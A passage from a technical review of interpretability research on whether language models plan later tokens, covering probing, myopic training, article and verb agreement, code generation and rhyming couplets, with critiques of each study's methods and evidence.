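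The gap between ordinary and myopic models grew with size in Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models. Their dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from models already trained in the ordinary way. The myopic versions inherited features that myopic training might never have produced, so their gaps are not directly comparable with GPT-2's.

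### Features with no immediate use

Even without pre-caching, a model can compute features that are useless for predicting the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, point out that a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature helps predict the next token at some positions, the model may also compute it at positions where it doesn't help. They call this circuit sharing. If a probe detects such a feature, researchers could mistake it for pre-caching.

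Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on children's stories and found a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. This gap of 0.76 is six times the one in GPT-2, though part of the difference may come from the method. In Wu and colleagues' version of myopic training, a later prediction can still train the weights that determine how it reads earlier values, while Rofin and colleagues block that too. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both kinds of model, so simple syntax does not seem to need pre-caching.

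They then examined Gemma 2 2B, which was too large to retrain. They removed one sparse autoencoder feature at a time and calculated

Q = (d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + …) / d₁,

where dₖ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the kth token ahead with and without the feature. A high Q means that the feature matters mainly for later tokens. The researchers also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and checked which features these maps relied on.

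If pre-caching made later tokens decodable, the maps should have relied mostly on features with a high Q, but they relied on these features less than on others. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. However, Q adds up effects over the whole remaining text, while the maps cover only a few tokens. A feature that prepares for something fifty tokens later would have a high Q but be no use to the maps.

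### How far ahead the information extends

As a control for their work on rhyme, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested how far ahead linear probes could predict tokens in ordinary text. They had models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families continue passages from the Pile, and trained probes to predict the token k places ahead, counting a prediction as correct if the token was among the probe's top five guesses. Accuracy fell steadily as k increased, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better in any layer than guessing the most frequent tokens.

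Each probe has hundreds of millions of weights, but Ma and Rui trained it on the continuations of only 1,000 passages, so more data might extend the limit somewhat. However, the same method, with the same number of examples, did far better at predicting the rhyme word of a couplet, which is also about eight tokens ahead on average. The limit therefore seems to depend on the text as well as the probe.

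Results are similar for written reasoning when the answer requires many steps. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict the final answer from internal states along a chain of thought. One task was to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, while the model was still counting, and exceeded 90% only after the last count. On easier tasks, early states contained a rough signal of the answer, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern matching rather than a worked-out plan.

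### Models trained on several future tokens

Training a model to predict several tokens at once might make it look further ahead. At each position, extra output heads predict the tokens after the next one, so the loss directly rewards information about them. The trained model can still generate one token at a time. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin et al., 2025) compared small models trained this way with ones trained only to predict the next token.

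They avoided probes that predict particular tokens, because such a probe may learn part of the task itself. They trained a network to compress the internal states over the whole prompt into one of a fixed set of codes, and another to do the same for the last-layer state behind each later token. They then counted how often the codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information,

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

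where A is the code for the prompt and B the code for the later state. It is zero if the two are unrelated. The researchers divided each value by the largest in the same experiment, so the numbers only allow comparisons within a task.

On sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. It stayed high on a path-finding task, in which the prompt listed a graph's connections in random order and the model had to write a path of four or six nodes from a fixed start to a fixed goal. For four-node paths, the prompt states shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

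Both kinds of training produced these patterns. Models trained to predict several tokens found the whole six-node path more often than models trained to predict one (85% against 60%), but did slightly worse on four-node paths (88% against 92%). The researchers found no consistent difference in how far ahead the models looked, so the task seems to affect this more than the training objective does.

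Mutual information can be high without a plan, because the list of connections in the prompt largely determines which paths are possible. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy. On the four-node task, the model's states at the prompt shared six to eight times as much information with the unwritten correct path as with the decoy. The researchers interpret this as awareness of alternatives. It also shows that the measure reflects the paths the prompt makes possible, as well as the one the model will write.

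### Whole responses

A model might settle general properties of a response before it settles any particular later token. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small neural networks to predict such properties from internal states at the prompt, before the model had written anything. They covered six properties:

- the length of the response
- the number of reasoning steps
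- which animal appears in a story
- the option chosen after an explanation
- whether the chosen answer is correct
- whether the model's verdict on a statement matches the facts

The probes did better than random guessing on all of them, and did better still on larger models within a family. The researchers also used states from during the response to predict the animal and the correctness of an answer. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview, then concentrates on local choices until the accumulated text makes the outcome clearer.

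Random guessing is a weak baseline for predicting response length from a model's internal state, because the wording of a request already gives a rough idea of the length. For example, a request for a detailed essay leads to a longer response than a request for a date. The internal state may represent the request without representing the length of the answer.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, included a control for this. They had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories, and used another model to mark the main events. Each event could involve a change within a character, between characters or in the story's world. They used the internal states at the end of each event to predict the types of the following events. For comparison, they made the same predictions from vectors that a separate model produced from the text so far.

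The model's internal states predicted event types better than the overall frequencies of those types did for at least the next four events, but they beat both main text-based predictors only for the next event. The internal states may therefore contain no more information about later events than a careful reader could infer from the story so far.

### The coming paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the content of a paragraph from the line break before it. They took the residual stream of Llama 3.2 3B at that line break and inserted it, at every layer, into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt. The copy then wrote a paragraph without access to the earlier text. In a second method, they trained a linear map from the residual stream to a vector that a separate program can turn into text.

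They compared the results with the original paragraph using cosine similarity between text vectors:

| Source of the paragraph | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Residual stream inserted into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| Blank prompt plus the first five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map to a text vector | 0.55 |
| Full original context | 0.82 |

The line break thus contains about as much information as the first five tokens of the paragraph. This information is mostly about the topic. A language model judge rated 76% of the paragraphs from the linear map as being in at least a related subject area, but only 3% as sharing moderately specific details with the original. Outlines of whole documents were even harder to recover.

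Pochinkov and colleagues also looked at when this information appears. They had Gemma 2 9B write two paragraphs on different topics and inserted states from positions around the break into a blank prompt. Similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The next topic seems to enter the residual stream only when the model is about to use it. This is possible because attention gives the model access to the original request at every step.

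### Forward and backward planning

Even a perfect prediction of later tokens would not prove that a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the coming numbers, but the model only has to add two each time. They therefore define planning by what a representation causes, and set two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the model has an internal representation of a later token or concept, beyond the next token, that causes it to write that token or concept.
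- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits the later token or concept.

Their example of the difference is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" at the position of "Texas". This representation meets the first condition if removing it stops the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. To meet the second, it would also have to cause the model to write "is". That is unlikely, since a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital of Texas.

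Hanna and Ameisen applied the first condition to the animal stories of Dong and colleagues. In Llama 3 8B, their probe also predicted which of four animals the model would write, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in almost every layer (guessing would give about 0.25). They then paired prompts that led to different animals and copied the internal state at the last token of the first prompt into the second, at all layers. If this state determined the animal, the model should have switched to the first prompt's animal. In every model tested, it did so in less than 10% of cases, and the animal usually did not change.

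The intervention changed only one position, so the model could still use the original story opening from the rest of the prompt. An earlier position might also have contained the information that determined the animal. The result still shows that a probe can succeed at a position that has little influence on the outcome. The stories also contained no sign of backward planning. In one, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but that description would have fitted many other animals.

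Jung and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they tried steering. They added a direction from one of their probes to the internal state at every new token, to make changes between characters more or less common. In OLMo 3.1 32B, strong steering worked in both directions but made the stories somewhat worse. In Gemma 4 31B, the same method gave no comparable control, although the probes had predicted its next events just as well. Because the researchers steered throughout the story, they could have influenced each event as the model wrote it, so the success in OLMo does not prove forward planning.

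Backward planning also differs from pre-caching, which involves information that doesn't help predict the next token. An early representation of "Austin" could be pre-caching, since it doesn't help predict "is". But representing "accountant" early helps a model choose "an" before it. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that at positions where models choose between "a" and "an", a Future Lens probe's top five guesses include the word after the article up to about 90% of the time. Myopic training would still reward this kind of looking ahead because it improves the next prediction, so a small myopia gap is not evidence against backward planning.

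## Articles, verbs and code chosen to suit a later token

The choice between "a" and "an" is the shortest case of backward planning, because it depends on the next word. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to write "an" one token before "accountant".

*We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* is a single-token study that explains part of this choice. GPT-2 large completes "I climbed up the apple tree and picked" with "an" if a similar sentence about a pear comes first. With a lemon tree instead, "a" is more likely. Patching a single MLP neuron from the apple run into the lemon run recovered 50% of the logit difference between "an" and "a". The neuron's output directly raises the logit of "an". This explains how the model produces the token, but not how it determines that a word starting with a vowel will follow. The model also predicts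 "an" too rarely. In a sample of about 10 million tokens, "an" occurred about 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times.

### Three agreement tasks

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the missing step in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In each of their tasks, the model should write a particular word and, before it, a short word that agrees with it:

| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation | Prompts |
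|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | 458 |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | 360 |
| el / la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el pulpo | 411 |

(The Spanish prompt describes an octopus, "pulpo", which is masculine.)

In the first task, 353 of the 458 prompts require "a", so a model that always writes "a" would be right 77% of the time. The researchers therefore measured recall for each form, which is how often the model predicts that form when the prompt requires it. The two smallest models always chose "a". Recall of "an" rose with model size and was above 0.8 in the 14B model.

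All the models handled "are" well. The two smallest failed on "is", the 4B model scored just below chance, and the 8B and 14B models made no mistakes. In Spanish, recall of "la" improved with size but never exceeded 0.6.

When the researchers supplied the correct verb, every model wrote the right number. The small models were almost as accurate after the wrong verb, which produces phrases like "there are 1 dog". They can do the subtraction, at least once the verb is in the text, but they don't use the result to choose the verb.

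By contrast, a wrong verb sharply reduced accuracy on the number in the 14B model and in a 32B model, which the researchers tested only on behaviour. After a wrong "is", both models tended to write "1". In these models, the verb in the text can override the result of the subtraction.

### Features for the planned word

Hanna and Ameisen then used transcoders to build a feature circuit for each prompt. In the 14B model's circuit for the accountant prompt, features for accounting activate features that promote the word "accountant", and these activate features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen call the features for the later word "planning features", although these seem to represent the word in any context.

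The researchers selected planning features automatically so they could test them across the whole dataset. Each feature had to be active at the last position of the prompt. It also had to either promote the planned word (or the word's first part) or have that word appear in five of the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly.

On prompts where a model chose the right article, setting its planning features to zero lowered the probability of "an" where "an" was correct, but had almost no effect where "a" was correct. On prompts where a model chose the wrong article, multiplying the features' activations by five greatly increased the probability of "an" where it was correct, and again barely affected "a". In a control test with the same number of random active features, removing them sometimes did harm, but boosting them did not help.

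The asymmetry makes sense if "a" is the default. A model can write "a" without any information about the next word, but it needs some to write "an". A study that used only words beginning with consonants would have found almost no effect and might have concluded that the models don't plan.

Boosting planning features also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so these features already influence the article. Both models had far fewer planning features active when they missed "an" than when they predicted it. Their failures seem to come at least partly from representing the later word too weakly before the article. The two smallest models rarely had any planning features active, while the 14B model had many whether or not it chose correctly.

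The base models were slightly better than the instruction-tuned ones at "an" but much worse at "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest this is because the article task resembles ordinary text, while the verb task involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises. In Spanish, the models had few planning features, and these often responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Removing or boosting these features had little effect.

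### Direct and indirect effects

The intervention results may have a simpler explanation. The vector that the "accountant" feature adds to the residual stream might happen to point partly in the direction of "an". If other features raise the logits of both articles, this overlap could be enough to favour "an" without any computation about which article fits.

To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker. Removing the features harmed the prediction less, and boosting them made it worse as often as better. Most of the original effect must therefore pass through other features, probably including those that promote "an".

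In a separate experiment, the models continued children's stories while steered with the same planning features. They often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The features' effect on the article therefore seems to depend on a context that already calls for one.

The steering experiment also provides evidence about forward planning because it measured the later word, whereas the experiments that removed or boosted features measured only the probability of the article. Steering shows that the features can cause the model to write "accountant" in another text, but not that they do so in the original sentence.

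Hanna and Ameisen also forced the wrong article and let the models continue. The best models still produced the planned word 30–40% of the time. A plan may have persisted despite the article, but the models may also have computed the word again from the description.

Chinese offers another test, because a measure word must come between a number and a noun, like "loaves" in "three loaves of bread". Using ten sentences, the researchers replaced the planning features of one with those of another. The measure word changed to the expected one in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. About half the effect remained when the other features were frozen, so the simpler explanation may account for more of it here. The researchers suggest that some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so a feature for the noun can promote them directly.

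### "An accountant" as one unit

These results would not show planning if the models store "an accountant" as a single unit and "an" is just its first token.

Hanna and Ameisen reply with the verb task. A model is much less likely to store "is 1" as a unit, yet removing the features for "1" makes "is" less likely, and boosting them makes it more likely. They conclude that the models do plan in these simple cases.

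The reply shows that a stored phrase can't easily explain both tasks. A stored phrase could still explain the article task, since the two tasks may use different mechanisms, and Hanna and Ameisen themselves think that models learn to plan separately for different tasks. The verb task also has another possible explanation. A feature for "1" may represent the fact that one dog is left, which the model needs to choose the verb whatever it writes next, even in a sentence like "Now there is only Rex". The feature would then promote "is" because one dog remains, not because the token "1" is coming.

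Adjectives would help test the stored-phrase explanation. Before "senior accountant", the right article is "a", even though "accountant" starts with a vowel. If a feature for "accountant" still promoted "an" there, the model would probably be relying on a stored phrase. If features for "senior" determined the article, the model would be fitting the article to the word that follows it.

### Steering the answer to a question

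In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They paired nouns that take "an" with nouns that take "a", such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions with each noun as the answer. Two worked examples in the prompt, answered with "a bicycle" and "an airplane", encouraged the models to include an article.

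To change an answer from "elephant" to "whale", the researchers computed

s = 1.5 × (average h for "whale" questions − average h for "elephant" questions),

where h is the residual stream at one position near the end of the question. They used 13 questions for each noun. They then added s at that position, in a single layer, while a model processed a new question. For each model, they chose the layer and position that worked best. The best position was usually the last word of the question, though the question mark worked better in some Llama and Qwen models.

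In all 23 models, steering towards "whale" and other nouns that take "a" made "a" more common and "an" less common. Steering the other way had the opposite effect. The target noun also appeared more often, but when the question strongly suggested the original answer, the target remained much rarer than on questions where it was the natural answer. Steering changed the noun more easily on questions that suited both nouns, such as one about an endangered large mammal.

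The intervention comes before the model writes anything, so its influence on the article must start with internal values. These results cover many more models than the transcoder study, including some with only 1 billion parameters, but they provide less evidence about the mechanism. In every pair, one noun takes "a" and the other takes "an", so the steering vector may contain information about the article as well as the noun and could change the article directly. The vector may also change what the question appears to be about, which would lead the model to work out a new answer when it reaches the answer line.

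Maar and colleagues addressed the first possibility in a small verb experiment with Gemma 3 27B. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The answer began with "Now there", and the model normally continued with "are 3". Steering at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the text without steering, the model never wrote "1". So for this question, steering must have changed the number through internal values, not just by changing the verb.

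Most of the other questions showed a much weaker effect. Across the test questions with the answer 3, steering produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. There were ten test questions for each answer, so one question like the example could account for almost all of the 9.4%. Steering from 1 to 3 produced "are" in 52.8% of cases but never produced "3". A vector that carries "plural" but not the number 3 would have this effect. The researchers describe the evidence for planning as suggestive.

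### Longer dependencies in code

An article depends on the next word, whereas a choice in a program may depend on code many tokens later. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained linear probes on two models working as coding agents, which read files, edit code and run tests over dozens of steps. From a model's internal values at one step, the probes could predict better than chance what the program would be like up to about 25 steps later, such as whether it would pass its tests.

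These predictions don't necessarily reflect a plan. The program changes only when the agent edits it, and the median run contains two edits, so the program may often be unchanged 25 steps later. Information about the task's difficulty would also help a probe predict success at any distance. Researchers have to intervene to find out whether a model uses information about later code to choose its next token.

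Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 2 2B in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, using sparse autoencoder features from the outputs of the model's MLPs. Suppose the model is about to write the token yₙ and will later write yₘ. A feature at an earlier position counts as planning for yₘ if it meets two criteria.

The first is future-token encoding, which means the feature promotes yₘ when researchers convert its output directly into logits. If W is the direction the feature writes to the residual stream and U is the model's final matrix, yₘ must be among the K tokens with the highest scores in UW. In the published examples, K is 10.

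The second is precursor influence. The researchers subtract αW from the residual stream at the feature's layer and position, where α sets the strength, and let the model generate the text again. Three changes must follow:

1. The next token, yₙ, changes.
2. At least one token between yₙ and yₘ changes.
3. yₘ no longer appears in the output.

If a feature promotes yₘ but affects the output only immediately before the model writes yₘ, the researchers call this improvisation.

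### Searching a whole program

Testing every feature at every layer and position would be impractical. With 26 layers, about 16,000 features per layer and 100 tokens, there are about 42 million combinations (the paper gives 4.2 million, apparently a slip). Nainani and colleagues therefore narrow the search in stages:

1. They find a circuit for the next token. They estimate each feature's effect with a gradient method related to attribution patching, then keep the smallest set that preserves at least 60% of the original prediction when all other features are zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
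2. They keep only features that promote a token the model writes later. They group features at the same layer and position that promote the same later token. A group has about 50 members on average.
3. They steer against each whole group at several strengths and check for the three changes. If the output turns into nonsense, they don't count it as planning.
4. For each group that passes, they work backwards through the text to find the earliest position where removing a feature still prevents the later token.
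5. They test the remaining features immediately before the later token, to identify cases of improvisation.

Even with these shortcuts, steering took about 240 of the study's 250 GPU hours. Grouping saves time but can hide differences between features, since a group may pass because of a few members while the rest have no effect.

### A comma before x[1]

One task asks for a function that sorts pairs of school subjects and marks by mark. Gemma writes

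`return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

The part after the comma makes Python sort by the second item in each pair, which has index 1 because Python counts from 0. Without it, Python would sort the pairs by subject name.

After `sorted(marks`, the model could write a closing bracket and still have valid code, but it writes a comma and, eight tokens later, "1". In the definition's terms, the comma is yₙ and "1" is yₘ. The search found a feature in the first layer, at the position of `sorted`, that promotes "1" more strongly than any other token. This meets the first criterion.

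Nainani and colleagues then steered against the features for "1". The model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma and left out the code `key=lambda x: x[`, so both the next token and the tokens in between changed. The new output also did not contain "1". These changes meet the second criterion. The resulting function failed its tests. The prompt does not contain the digit "1", so the model could not have copied it from there. The researchers conclude that the model writes the comma because it is planning to write "1".

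The experiment shows that the features influence the comma, but it is weaker evidence about "1". Once the model closes the bracket, an index no longer fits, so the second and third changes follow from the first. The features might represent something more general, such as sorting by a chosen value, that makes both the comma and "1" more likely.

To separate these possibilities, a researcher could restore `, key=lambda x: x[` to the text as a forced prefix while still suppressing the features at `sorted`, then check whether the model writes "1" or another index. If "1" became less likely, the features would affect the index as well as the comma. If its probability didn't change, the features might affect only the comma, or the model might work out the index again from the task description.

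### Results on 60 programming tasks

Nainani and colleagues took their tasks from MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a collection of short Python exercises with tests. They selected 60 that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma solves. The pipeline classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and assigned neither label to the other 36. The model also switched between planning and improvisation within a single program.

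In one planning case, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. It began with `digits.sort()`. Suppressing features for "sort" just before this line made it write a loop that finds the largest single digit, which fails the tests. In another, it had to compute the nth tetrahedral number, for which the formula is

T(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2) / 6.

Suppressing features for the "2" in this formula before the opening bracket made the model write `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1`, which is wrong.

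The researchers label some cases "can't say". In one, the later token was "for", which was already in the prompt, so the features might have been responding to the earlier word. In another, suppressing features for a minus sign removed it, but the output became a long series of quotation marks instead of a program. A third case had both problems. The later token, an opening bracket, was already in the prompt, and steering produced a stream of "the".

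Excluding tokens that are already in the prompt avoids false claims of planning, but it also makes the results less representative. Programs constantly reuse keywords, brackets and variable names, so the exclusion removes many of the tokens a model might plan for. The 13 planning cases therefore don't give a good estimate of how often Gemma plans when it writes code.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

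The researchers then gave the 24 classified tasks to the base version of Gemma 2 2B:

| Tasks | Instruction-tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 13 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Improvisation | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The instruction-tuned model's perfect scores only reflect how the researchers chose the tasks. The base model's results are more informative, because if its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, all six would have been planning tasks only about 1% of the time. But planning tasks may be harder for other reasons. A program that needs a sort key or a closed formula gives a weaker model more chances to make a mistake, whether or not it plans.

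The researchers also ran their pipeline on the base model and often found planning there. On the tetrahedral task, the base model had features for the correct later token, "2", but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. On the digit-list task, the base model planned towards "max" and never sorted the list. When the researchers suppressed the instruction-tuned model's plan to sort, it wrote the same wrong program.

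Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. The two examples support this because the base model can represent a later token and still choose the wrong one. However, the sparse autoencoders came from the base model, so they may describe the instruction-tuned model less accurately and miss features that tuning created.

### What the criteria miss and what they wrongly include

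Taken literally, the criteria exclude "an accountant". If yₙ is "an" and yₘ is "accountant", no tokens lie between them, so the second required change is impossible. The researchers say elsewhere that their criteria work at any distance, so they may not have intended this exclusion. Removing that requirement for adjacent tokens would fix this.

The criteria can also miss a plan that does not affect the next token. Suppose a model has already represented the index it will use for sorting, but would write a comma next whichever index it chose. Suppressing that representation would change the index but not the comma, so the test at the comma would fail. Other plans may not correspond to a particular token. For example, a model could represent "use recursion" without promoting any one word in the later code. The decoding step may miss such a feature, and it is also less reliable in early layers.

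Strong steering can produce the opposite error by pushing the model onto a different but fluent path, where many later tokens will disappear whether or not the model had planned them. Steering equally hard along random directions would show how often this happens. Some features also promote one later token among ten and otherwise seem unrelated to the task. Nainani and colleagues found features of this kind that met both criteria, and suggest requiring that features represent one concept more clearly.

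The tetrahedral example contains a clearer false positive. The pipeline traces the plan for "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find". Up to that point, the prompt contains only a request for a Python function "to find" something. The words "nth tetrahedral number" come afterwards, and the attention mask keeps any information about them out of the internal values at "find". Suppressing the feature may well change the program, but the feature can't represent a plan to use a formula for a problem that appears only later in the prompt.

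## Rhyming couplets

To choose between "a" and "an", a model has to look one word ahead. In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the first line restricts a word that comes about eight tokens later, and the words leading up to the rhyme also have to make sense. The model could write most of the second line before looking for a rhyme, or choose a rhyme first and write a line that leads to it.

### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

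In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers built a feature circuit for "rabbit" with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each contribute to the MLP outputs of many later layers. An important group of features was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining features for the rhyme and the topic just before the last word.

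In this circuit, features at "it" activate features for words with a similar ending. Those activate features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", which promote further features at the end of the second line that make the model write "rabbit". To find out where the candidates matter, the researchers suppressed both and amplified a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at one position at a time, and it affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

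The candidates also influence the words that lead up to them. In the circuit for "like", the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku dropped the comparison and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The model therefore seems to plan forward to a rhyme and backward from it to the words that come before.

The researchers then inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which is fluent but doesn't rhyme. In a poem about rain, inserting "rabbit" produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

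The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan that researchers insert, not how often it makes one. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or Haiku may not have planned the rhyme. Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers have had to look for the same behaviour in other models.

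### Steering the rhyme in open models

Maar and colleagues steered rhymes in the same 23 open models that they tested on questions. They computed the steering vectors as they had for the questions, but from 85 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds, such as "-ight" and "-ing". They added a vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and let the model write the second line.

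Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. Most models then used the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly even without steering. Gemma 2 9B normally followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steering it towards "-ight" produced "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which diverges from the normal line several words before the rhyme.

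Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it worked slightly less well than steering at the last word.

Even these two models may select the rhyme sound before the specific word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer them toward either "light" or "night" after a first line ending in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so the rhyme sound alone could not determine which one appeared. Steering at the line break changed the target word's frequency by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. However, the researchers computed the steering vectors from only a few couplets, which may have weakened the effect.

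### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

Maar and colleagues traced how the rhyme reaches the second line by looking for points where steering strongly changed the next token. One of their couplets starts with "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", and Gemma 2 9B continues "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the researchers steered the model towards an "-ain" rhyme at the line break, "sun and rain" became more likely than "every trick" after "enduring".

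They measured the logit of "sun" minus the logit of "every", which rose from −2.6 without steering to 5.48 with it. They then ran the model without steering and patched in the outputs of just two attention heads, 30.3 and 31.15, from the steered run. The difference was now 4.61, so these two heads recovered

(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) ≈ 0.89

of the steering effect. In four couplets, the share ranged from 59% to 93%. In one of them, the heads recovered 66% of the effect, but the original continuation still had the higher logit.

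Throughout the second line, both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they contribute to the prediction only at some positions, usually towards the end. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then convert what the heads copy into particular words. In the brick couplet, the score compares tokens that come before the rhyme word, so the heads help the model prepare for the rhyme as well as produce it. Maar and colleagues did not establish whether other models also rely on so few heads.

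### Fetching the rhyme near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen3 models on 985 first lines. The 14B model rhymed exactly in about 60% of cases, and in about 80% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme. They then built feature circuits for up to 100 successful couplets per model.

The larger models show little sign of planning when they begin the second line. Towards the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending become active. These cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark a line ending, and to bring forward features for the sound of that ending. For example, after "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14B model retrieves the "-ayed" sound partway through the second line and ends the line with "laid".

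Interventions support this account in all the models except the smallest. At the start of the second line, amplifying the features for an approaching line ending made the models rhyme more than two tokens early, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing the same features reduced rhyming accuracy from 100% to below 20% on couplets the models had previously rhymed, although the lines stayed fluent. Suppressing the line-ending features in the first line had a similar effect. Diverting the attention of five heads from the end of the first line also reduced accuracy, but less.

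Hanna and Ameisen also replaced the sound features at the end of the first line with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which the researchers count as forward planning. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line diverged from the original sooner than random sampling would explain. This shows that the features affect the words before the rhyme, but it doesn't show that those words suit the new rhyme.

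Some circuits showed more specific preparation for the word that ended the line. In the 14B model, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". In a separate test, such features were amplified while the models continued children's stories, and in one story "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". Larger models more often adapted the words before the target word, the word whose feature was amplified. Even in the 14B model, though, only about 10% of outputs were coherent, contained the target word and adapted the words before it. Such features were found in only a small minority of couplets.

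### Two tests of backward planning

Maar and colleagues conclude that all 23 of their models plan backwards, while Hanna and Ameisen find little evidence of backward planning. Both studies included Qwen3 models, so differences between model families cannot fully explain the disagreement. Both groups removed the last word of a line and checked whether the remaining words led to the intended rhyme, but under different conditions.

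Maar and colleagues used a regeneration test:

1. The model writes a second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
2. The researchers delete the first line and the last word, leaving "And stood for years, enduring every".
3. The model completes this fragment without steering. The researchers count how often the new last word rhymes with "brick".
4. They repeat the procedure with lines written under steering. From the line ending in "rain", they keep "And stood for years, enduring sun and", and count words that rhyme with "rain".

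Without the first line, the model has no instruction to rhyme with anything. If it still produces the intended sound unusually often, the fragment itself must favour that sound. All 23 models produced the intended sound more often than chance, as estimated from how often the other rhyme sounds appeared. Steered lines also led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

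Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the steered line "licenses" the new rhyme, meaning that it suits that rhyme better than the original line does:

1. The model writes one line without steering and another while steered towards a new rhyme, such as "-ain".
2. The researchers delete the last word of each line but keep the first line of the couplet. This leaves "brick" in the text, followed by either "enduring every" or "enduring sun and".
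3. The model completes both versions while still steered towards "-ain". If "enduring sun and" suits the new rhyme better, it should produce more "-ain" words.
4. The model completes both versions again without steering, and the researchers count words that rhyme with "brick".

With steering on, the Qwen3 models produced the new rhyme about equally often after the original words and after the steered ones. Without steering, they produced the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time after the original words and about 60% of the time after the steered ones. The researchers had selected couplets that the models rhymed correctly, which inflates the first figure, so the gap is only tentative evidence that the original words led to the original rhyme.

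The two tests can disagree about the same pair of lines. Suppose a model has these chances of ending with an "-ain" word (the numbers are made up):

| Condition | After "enduring every" | After "enduring sun and" |
|---|---|---|
| First line deleted, no steering (regeneration) | 2% | 60% |
| First line kept, steering on (licensing) | 65% | 70% |

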